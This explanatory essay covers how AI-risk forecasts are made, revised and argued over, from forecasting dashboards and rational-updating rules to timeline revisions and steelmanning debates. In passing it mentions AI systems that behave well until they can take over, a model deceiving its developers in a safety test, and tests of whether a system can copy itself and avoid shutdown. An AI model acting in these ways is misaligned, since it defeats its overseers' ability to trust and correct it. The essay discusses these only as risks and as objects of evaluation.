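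On questions with known answers, forecasters scored on how well they predicted another group's forecasts did about as well as those scored against the actual outcomes. No one can run that comparison for extinction, where the method gives people a reason to hide unusual opinions. A forecaster who believes 10%, but expects the other group to say 2%, gets the best score by saying 2%. The method also doesn't penalize mistakes that both groups share. In 2022, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and they could have predicted each other's answers perfectly without discovering the error.

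Answers about other people's opinions are easy to misread, too. The expert panel had to predict what share of its members would decide, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities that progress would be rapid. But a panellist who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even though she was certain that most would choose something else. Readers pointed out the mistake in comments on the institute's announcement, and the institute corrected its report.

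### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard on which AI systems forecast disasters. Every week, each system searches the web and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median forecast of four leading models.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures at launch, AI models' forecasts of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity were 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts' forecasts were much lower for 2050 and 2100, at 2% and 5%. The forecasts also varied by model. For 2050, the figure was 1.5% from Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.5% from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

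AIRO also forecasts smaller losses, such as AI incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times*, saw this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones.

How much researchers can learn about very large disasters from small ones depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose disasters that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. A disaster that kills 800 million is 800,000 times as large. If frequency is inversely proportional to size, we should expect one that large every 8 million years. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of size, we should expect one about every 9,000 years. A long list of small disasters would help researchers choose between these relationships, but they would still have to assume that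 the same relationship holds for disasters far larger than any on the list.

That assumption is especially doubtful for AI. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would cause few small losses before then. Because AIRO includes financial losses as well as deaths, a series of expensive cyberattacks could also reach one of its thresholds without killing anyone.

Sources also disagree somewhat about how well AI systems forecast. The institute says that in July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, also says that AI is now close to skilled humans, but compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of May, the best human forecasters on the prediction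 site Metaculus still beat individual AI systems. Many claims to the contrary came from tests on questions whose answers were already known.

Even if AI systems matched human forecasters on ordinary questions, that would not show that they can forecast AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, they have underestimated AI progress, as people have. Experts at the institute also said that telling a model to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't help much, because the model raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the consequences. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO relies on conditional questions for its estimate that unusually fast progress over six months would make a catastrophe by 2030 about 1.4 times as likely.

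The weekly updates will show how the models' estimates change in response to news, and researchers will gradually be able to score the forecasts of smaller losses. The headline forecast will be much harder to check, because even if the true chance of catastrophe in the first twelve months were 0.1%, ten times AIRO's estimate, there would still be a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe.

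## What does changing a public estimate show?

Nobody can yet check a p(doom) estimate against the outcome, but readers can check whether a person's successive estimates make sense together. Someone who gives several public estimates leaves a record of when they changed their mind and sometimes why.

A rational forecaster's credence today must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her p(doom) is 10%. She can consistently think there is a one-in-eight chance that new evidence will move her to 80% and a seven-in-eight chance that it will move her to 0%, because

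1/8 × 80% + 7/8 × 0% = 10%

If she thought her estimate had a one in four chance of moving to 80% and would otherwise fall to 0%, the average would be 20%, and she should say 20% now. She can expect her estimate to change a lot, and even think it more likely to fall than to rise, but she can't expect it to rise on average.

### Carlsmith on predictable updating

After OpenAI released GPT-4, many people tried it and became more worried about AI. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) says this made sense for anyone surprised by how good the system was. People who had expected AI to improve that fast should have been worried already.

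He imagined someone who gives an 80% chance that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, her p(doom) will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her p(doom) today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She will probably become more worried, but only by 8 points, and the smaller chance of a 32-point fall balances this. Someone who gives the same 80% chance and would say 50% after seeing such a system is making a mistake if she says 10% today, because those numbers imply a p(doom) of at least 40%.

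Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. His 2021 estimates implied a risk of about 8% if the dangerous kind of system arrived by 2070. Soon after publishing, he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that if machines could outdo people at science and strategy. This helps explain why he more than doubled his estimate within about a year.

It is debatable whether Carlsmith should have trusted that future fear. He points out that someone with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she boards, but that is no reason to think it more likely now. The rule applies only if she expects her later credences to be reasonable. Carlsmith decided to trust his future self, who will have seen more, but said this was a judgement call.

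The rule also limits how far a credence is likely to rise. Someone at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, since a 20% chance would by itself imply a credence of at least 2% today. The limit is very strict for tiny estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, though he doubts that such estimates make sense. Anyone with that estimate should see at most a 1-in-50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. The same limit applies to falls, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

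People who think doom unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in, but Carlsmith describes an exception that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. After a mile, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, even though you still expect to live. In the same way, someone who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be safe can expect to worry more as it gets closer. But the boat example only allows a rise from 8% to 10%, so if your estimate is 50% after you pass the place for the sign, something else must have changed it.

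Carlsmith wasn't sure he had seen enough new evidence to justify doubling his estimate, and concluded that he had probably just been wrong in 2021. He thought people should say "oops" rather than keep a new number close to an old one for the sake of consistency.

His level of worry still varied from day to day, as it had in 2021. A reader calculated that someone whose estimate is 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of it rising to 30% and falling back ten times in a row. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answers depend on which part they are thinking about. If she is right, people could reasonably average their answers from several days, and readers should not take each day's number as a response to news.

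### Measuring how much a person changes her mind

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule into a test that can be used without knowing what evidence a person saw. They measured uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's credence. This is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measured movement by squaring each change in credence and adding up the squares. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

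The proof is short. If a credence moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Since *q* must equal *p* on average, the right-hand side averages zero.

The forecaster at 10% passes this test. She has a one-in-eight chance of going to 80%, a change of 0.7, and a seven-in-eight chance of going to 0%, a change of 0.1. Her expected movement is therefore 0.49/8 + 7 × 0.01/8 = 0.07. Her uncertainty starts at 0.09 and will be 0.16 at 80% or zero at 0%, which averages 0.02 given those chances, so its expected fall is also 0.07.

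Someone can therefore change her mind often, as long as she tends to end up more certain. A person who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer should have a total movement of 0.25 on average. Augenblick and Rabin showed that the total would exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds 0.16, so after about 13 swings we could be fairly confident that she was not updating rationally. A single p(doom) that someone has changed three or four times has rarely moved enough for us to conclude this.

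Augenblick and Rabin analyzed forecasts of world events by 3,408 volunteers between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty they resolved. This was partly a stable habit, since volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. Prices on a large betting exchange came close to moving by the right amount.

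In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who adjusts her p(doom) after every AI product launch could easily move it too far after most launches and not far enough when something important happens.

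### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has kept an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over much of its own development in 2027. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland each saw a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

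The last row of the table comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from a forecasting model, and better AI scores on research tasks than he had guessed |
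| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about how far AI that passes tests still is from doing real work. Lifland: early dates from the finished models |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: broad agreement with another researcher. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: first results from a new model |
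| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: his own adjustments to the new model's results |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Both: faster progress in AI programming than they had expected |

Several newspapers misreported how far Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. They compared the single most likely year given in 2025 with the output of a later model based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. He had never been confident about 2027, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

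The rule on expected updates doesn't apply to medians, so Kokotajlo didn't necessarily break it when his date moved later four times in a row. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AGI will arrive in 2028 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2040, and she will soon find out which. Her median is 2028. It will either stay there or move to 2040, so she should expect it to move later on average. Augenblick and Rabin's test can't be applied to a list of dates either, because it requires a measure of how uncertain the forecaster was about each one. To use the test, someone would have to collect Kokotajlo's successive probabilities for a fixed claim, such as that AGI will exist by the end of 2027.

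Lifland's older forecasts are a little more suspicious. His median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. That is weak evidence that he was adjusting too slowly, but it would have been a good reason for him to ask where his next estimate was likely to go.

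Lifland's explanations are also patchy. In July 2022 he said he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests. But he later wrote "I forget why I updated" about his 2024 move from 2038 to 2035, and thought it was partly because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. Their opinions may have been good evidence. But if those people had also moved towards one another's views, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, and readers can't tell from Lifland's estimate whether that happened.

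### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project also compared *AI 2027* with what happened. In February, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90%.

Some of that rise may have come from changes in the grading. The authors had dropped some old predictions and split one of their estimates in two. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research when the scenario began. AI Futures Project explained to a reader that a study published after *AI 2027* had shown the original figure was too high.

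These details are available because the forecasters made specific predictions and reported their misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and their largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of attention. That might be fair, but forecasters are often tempted to find fault with a measure after their prediction fails.

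In August they also reported that their expected dates had become slightly earlier. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because three ways of forecasting automated programming gave him similar answers. He had chosen the inputs for all three himself, though before seeing the results. They acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked inputs that confirmed their existing views.

The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. Until then, the group had not made clear whether it was allowing for delays such as government limits on AI. It now assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible. Some differences between the old and new forecasts may therefore reflect this new assumption rather than a change of mind. Someone who expects such delays should expect AGI later than the new forecasts suggest.

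Crowd forecasts are even harder to interpret. The community forecast on Metaculus combines many people's predictions, so it can change when different people take part. If 50 people predict 2030 and 51 predict 2040, the median is 2040. If two newcomers then predict 2030, the median moves to 2030, although nobody has changed their mind. Members can also interpret the same question differently. When Kokotajlo answered a question about human-level AI on the site in 2018, he took it to mean something more demanding than its wording required.

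### When p(doom) changes

By December 2023, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. At 20%, he should have seen at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching 80%, so the change was not wildly improbable. But moving from odds of 1:4 to 4:1 takes strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 16. Lists of famous people's p(doom)s usually give only the numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Hendrycks had learned something new about AI, reconsidered an old argument or started to define doom differently.

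Robins's change is easier to follow. He first published an estimate of 3.38%, reached 8% during his 2025 conversation with Shapira, and gave 17.42% in 2026. If all three numbers refer to the same event, his odds increased about sixfold. Anyone can listen to the conversation and judge the arguments behind the first increase. Robins learned little from it about new AI systems, but he heard objections he had not fully considered, and real people can learn from arguments as well as experiments. But if he had expected Shapira to persuade him, he should have raised his estimate before they spoke.

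A published change is most useful when the author states the old and new numbers for the same event, says what changed her mind, and explains how much that moved the estimate. Kokotajlo did part of this in April 2026. He had thought that AI could replace a company's programmers once it could succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. The performance of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 persuaded him to lower the task length to one year. A critic can dispute that step without arguing about the whole forecast.

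A missed prediction does not always justify a large change in a forecast. After forecasters overestimated AI's progress in 2025, Epoch AI argued that they did not need to update much as a group, although some individuals should. People can agree about how fast test scores will rise but disagree about what those scores mean for human-level AI, so the same miss can matter much more to one person's forecast than to another's.

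Frequent revision alone is poor evidence of good judgement. It may mean that someone follows the news closely, or that she overreacts to it. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of some event throughout a 30-day month. One forecaster says 30% every day, while another alternates daily between 20% and 40%. The second revises her estimate 29 times and may look more open-minded, but her expected Brier score is 0.01 worse.

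## Does arguing against an opponent's strongest case help?

Robins raised his p(doom) in one conversation because Shapira gave him objections he had not fully considered. Most people who think about AI risk have nobody like Shapira to argue with, so they have to find the best objections to their views themselves. Steelmanning is supposed to help, but rationalists disagree about whether it does, partly because people use the word for several different activities.

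### Four ways to treat an argument

Suppose a worried friend tells a sceptic, "A very intelligent AI would want to take over the world."

The sceptic could start with charitable interpretation, which means choosing the most sensible meaning the words allow. She could take "want" to mean only that the system would act in ways that gain it power, not that it would enjoy power like a film villain. We use the word this way when we say a chess program wants to protect its queen. This reading adds nothing to the friend's argument and only avoids assuming that he is being silly.

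A sceptic who steelmans her friend's case for AI risk supplies an argument of her own, which may be better than his but isn't one he made. For example, she may think that intelligence gives a machine no reason to seek power, but that companies will keep copying whichever systems earn the most money and win the most customers. After many rounds of this, the surviving systems might be good at gaining power even though nobody intended it.

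Rapoport's rules require a critic to consult her opponent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised them in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) and credited them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic should first restate her opponent's position so well that he wishes he had put it that way. She should then list the points on which they agree and say what she has learned from him before offering any criticism.

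If the sceptic asked her friend what he meant, he might say instrumental convergence, the idea that a system could seek power because power helps with almost any goal, without valuing power for its own sake. She would repeat this back to him, agree that safety tests might miss such a tendency, and admit that she had been confusing it with ambition. Then she could object that present systems don't pursue goals so single-mindedly.

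The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in 2011, after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. To take it, the sceptic would write a statement as if she were worried about AI, and people who really are worried would try to pick it out from genuine ones. She would have to include reasons that believers find important, even if she finds them weak. She would also have to leave out her clever point about companies if believers rarely make it, so an excellent steelman can fail the test.

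In an ideological Turing test, the judges must not know who wrote what. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira labelled part of his 2026 debate with the investor Steven Balik "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test", but Balik knew who he was talking to. There must also be enough judges. If ten judges guess at random between a genuine statement and an imitation, there is a 38% chance that at least six will choose correctly.

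### The dispute among rationalists

In 2008 Steven Kaas, a writer in the early rationalist community, advised that "if you're interested in producing truth, you will fix your opponents' arguments for them." A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is true needs the best reasons for it, whoever thinks of them.

By 2017 Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had both publicly opposed the habit of steelmanning people. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued at greater length that it was good to be civil and to be able to pass an Ideological Turing Test, that "charity" was too vague a word to be useful, and that steelmanning was a niche skill.

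Bensinger worried that people who steelman a view will replace it with one they find more plausible. This is most likely with unfamiliar views, which seem to need the most repair because they depend on background beliefs the listener doesn't share. The sceptic in the example might decide that regulating competition between companies would solve the problem she had invented. Her friend would be no less worried, because his argument applies equally to an AI built by a monopoly.

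People who steelman an opponent can replace his values with their own in the same way. Suppose a man wants AI developed quickly so that it can cure diseases sooner, while his critic cares mostly about preventing catastrophe. She might steelman him by suggesting that faster development would keep AI out of the hands of a more reckless country. If she then decides that it wouldn't, she may think she has refuted his best argument, even though she hasn't considered the benefit to patients.

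Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, replied to Bensinger with the opposite view, that steelmanning is a normal part of working out what is true and passing an Ideological Turing Test is the niche skill. He compared discussion to code review, in which one programmer sees a flaw and suggests a fix, and another may see a flaw in the fix. They can do this by reading the code, without being able to imitate its author. But Davis accepted that someone who can't follow an argument should say so instead of trying to improve it.

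Readers of the two posts found problems with both views. A person who has five reasons for a belief may mention only two, because one seems too obvious to state and the others would take too long to explain. An opponent who improves those two may end up with a weaker case than the person already had. But taking everyone's words exactly as stated can waste time. One reader had argued about free will with a religious acquaintance for over an hour before learning that the acquaintance accepted his main point and objected only to how he put it.

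Bensinger's advice seems better for a conversation, where the other person can explain what she means, and Davis's seems better for deciding what to believe. People in AI safety also have another reason to steelman sceptics. Those who are convinced by the first arguments they encounter for AI risk are more likely to keep reading and writing about it, so believers may have produced most of the detailed work. The sceptical case could look weak partly because fewer people have spent years on it.

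A good steelman should usually change a credence only a little, because clever people can make a persuasive case for many false claims. Suppose someone can do this for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Making a persuasive case for a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a credence of 10% to about 14%. They should update more if the exercise turns up a fact they didn't know.

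In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic asks them to be willing to make the strongest case for positions they don't hold, in terms that people who hold those positions would recognise.

### What experiments have tested

The best-known experiment on opposing arguments is *Considering the Opposite* (1984) by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. It built on an earlier study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two pieces of research, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting they don't. Each side thought the research supporting its own view was better done, and people reported more extreme opinions afterward.

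Lord and his colleagues repeated this experiment with two new instructions. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first instruction did little to reduce the bias, but the second reduced it greatly. The researchers found a similar benefit in another experiment, in which people tested a guess about someone's personality.

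Readers of AI news can easily use this method. Someone who is worried about AI may read that a model deceived its developers in a safety test and think the test was well designed. She can ask whether she would have thought so if the model had behaved perfectly. But the method isn't quite steelmanning, because the participants only had to judge evidence the researchers gave them, not construct a case for the other side. The experiment also couldn't show that their opinions became more accurate, because there was no agreed answer about the death penalty to compare them with.

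An older experiment used questions with known answers. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people two-choice general-knowledge questions and had them state how confident they were in their answers. Confidence matched accuracy better when people first wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a reason it might be right. This supports the idea that looking for opposing arguments improves calibration, though thinking of one reason against a trivia answer is much easier than building a case for a rival view of the future.

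Steelmanning may work less well in a group. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which the experimenters had assigned someone to argue the same position. People who heard the sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas. The assigned advocates did less well even when they believed the position they were assigned. In a related experiment by Nemeth and her colleagues, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for their original opinion.

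A public steelman can look much like this sort of role-play. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) invited people at a rationalist conference to challenge his claim that godlike AI was coming soon. The first challenger, Igor, said he would "steelman the claim that it's not". He argued that such a system might need more power than the Earth can supply. He also compared increasing intelligence to polishing a ball, and suggested that humans might already be nearly smooth. Shapira replied to the first point that a human brain runs on only 20 watts. If Nemeth's results apply here, the audience would have got more from someone who was plainly arguing his own view. Those results are much less relevant to someone who steelmans privately, since she has no audience to win over.

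People have also tried the Ideological Turing Test. In 2011 the blogger Leah Libresco, then an atheist, had atheists and Christians answer questions both as themselves and as members of the other group, and asked readers to guess which answers were sincere. The psychologists Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford have since developed a research version, which they describe as a measure of open-mindedness and perspective-taking. The test can show how well people understand their opponents, but not whether that understanding makes their own beliefs more accurate, since someone could learn to imitate an astrologer perfectly without learning anything about the planets.

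None of these experiments tested steelmanning itself. Researchers could do so by asking forecasters to predict next year's AI progress and having a random half of them write the best case against each of their predictions. They could then compare the two halves' Brier scores. For half of the questions, people who hold the opposing view could write that case instead, which would show whether a real opponent helps more than an imagined one.

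### *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, is the most thorough attempt to make the two sides of the AI debate understand each other. The institute's 2022 tournament had rewarded people for persuading one another but barely narrowed the gap between them. For this study, the researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and paid them to find out why.

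Eleven participants, all specialists, were concerned about AI, and the other eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project.

At the end, the median member of the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. In odds, these estimates are 1:4 and about 1:832, so the median sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 200 to reach 20%.

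The researchers found moderate evidence that the participants had not misunderstood each other. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, during the project and in later surveys. This suggests that people can understand a view well and still give it almost no credence, although the participants did not take a blind Ideological Turing Test.

The participants were most interested in questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a discovery would worry them, and the concerned group said they would be somewhat reassured if years of further progress produced no such system. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the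 two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

Other cruxes tended to matter to only one side. The concerned group cared most about whether alignment research would succeed. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies, or would seek power in ways people could observe. Faster economic growth and better test scores, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes for either group.

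Both groups thought it very likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100. They disagreed more about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. They also differed on how well society would respond. When the researchers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in human wellbeing, the estimates were much closer. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%.

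These disagreements reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what had happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made the same complaint more harshly in remarks quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), saying that people worried about AI build a chain of abstract reasoning and add "one dubious assumption after another".

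The study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how often discussion changes minds. But both groups' views changed little after 25 hours or more of reading and argument, which makes it less plausible that they disagreed only because they hadn't heard the other side's best points, a common explanation. Listening may still have made both groups' beliefs better founded without making them more alike.

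### A statement that both sides signed

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two groups debated several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make most arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor titled one section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

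That July, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They tried to find something about the near future that they strongly disagreed on, and were surprised when they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was also there, wrote a first draft of what they agreed on. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November.

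It lists eleven points of agreement and defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning new tasks and working independently. The authors all think that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade, and that it probably won't arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team accepted the last point "only barely", because they still thought 2027 was plausible.

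All of them thought that AI could outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should be open about their safety measures. They thought governments should watch for any company that tries to automate AI research in secret.

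The two sides still disagree about part of each point. Narayanan and Kapoor think high test scores say little about whether AI can do a job, while *AI 2027* treats some of the tests as important evidence about how soon AI will automate research. Both sides expected high scores, so neither has to change its mind when AI systems get them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. And they put more trust in outside controls on AI, which *AI 2027* expects to fail once AI is much more capable than people.

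Editing a document together is closer to Rapoport's rules than to steelmanning, because neither side had to guess what the other thought. A government could also adopt several of the resulting recommendations without first deciding who is right about the 2030s.

The statement did not serve as a crux, though. One reader asked the authors what they might observe in the next two or three years that would most change each side's mind. The authors had already said they were working on measures to tell their two futures apart early. The workshop and *Roots of Disagreement* suggest why this is difficult. In both, people with very different fears expected fairly similar things in the next few years.

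### Critics who steelman the case for AI safety

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor said they would steelman some of the arguments made by AI safety researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). They began with the claim that society spends far too little on preventing catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was pandemics. In 2019 an international panel warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing for it would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. At least eleven high-level panels and commissions had made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after Covid-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that voters reward spending on relief more than spending on prevention.

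They thought the problem was worse in cybersecurity, where few people even try to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet. They found his wording somewhat exaggerated but thought the possibility deserved study. Five years earlier, Narayanan had been telling his students that a chain of failures could disable most of the internet for a long time.

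This is a good steelman because it gives people who don't expect superintelligence a reason to support some of the same precautions. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly set aside superintelligence, the part of the argument that many people in AI safety consider most important. Kokotajlo would hardly recognise what remains as his case for worrying, so the steelman would fail an Ideological Turing Test.

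Narayanan and Kapoor avoided the dishonest version of this substitution by telling readers that they were defending only some of the arguments and still strongly disagreed with the case for existential risk from AI. Many critics had dismissed warnings from AI executives and whistleblowers as hype, but the two thought the warnings could be sincere and still wrong.

### Alexander and Pinker

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He was angry about social media posts in which, he said, Pinker had called people like him paranoid. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*. He has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

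In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down the debate, arguing that formal debates force complicated questions into two sides and reward clever put-downs. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, apologised for any offence, and said they agreed on almost everything. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, Pinker also admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He worried about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper limits, and wanted independent oversight and human control.

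Pinker followed two of Rapoport's rules by listing points of agreement and admitting where he had been wrong. He had more trouble with the first rule, which is to restate the other side's position in a form its holders would welcome. He wrote that doomsday scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing until it reaches "perfect omniscience". Alexander replied that his argument didn't require omniscience, only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass people.

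Some readers had made a similar complaint about Pinker's 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, one regretted that Pinker had discussed AI for years without showing that he knew about instrumental convergence. Another took his phrase about an "alpha-male lust for domination" as a sign that he had not understood the argument. Most of these readers disagreed with Pinker, which makes them the right people to judge an Ideological Turing Test, but they knew the words were his and may have been looking for faults.

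Alexander did better at representing his opponent, at least at first, because he quoted Pinker's argument before answering it. Pinker had written that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered the first part directly, citing research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the differences between AI systems' scores on a wide range of tests. He also compared intelligence to size. People can argue about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than either.

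The comparison is a good reply to the claim that "more intelligent than humans" makes no sense, but it doesn't address Pinker's stronger point, about observation and experiment. A steelman of that point might be that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for clinical trial results and could not discover by thought alone how a real economy or army would respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view about building strong AGI, so nobody has to invent the steelman. Alexander could read it in the statement that his co-authors on *AI 2027* had signed.

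Alexander also used Pinker's record against him. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, had pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and says Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. This is fair evidence that Pinker underestimated progress, as he had already conceded, but much weaker evidence about whether a more capable AI would try to harm anyone.

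Alexander did not try to follow Rapoport's other rules. He called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and said he had proposed the debate to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watch him squirm, not to seek truth.

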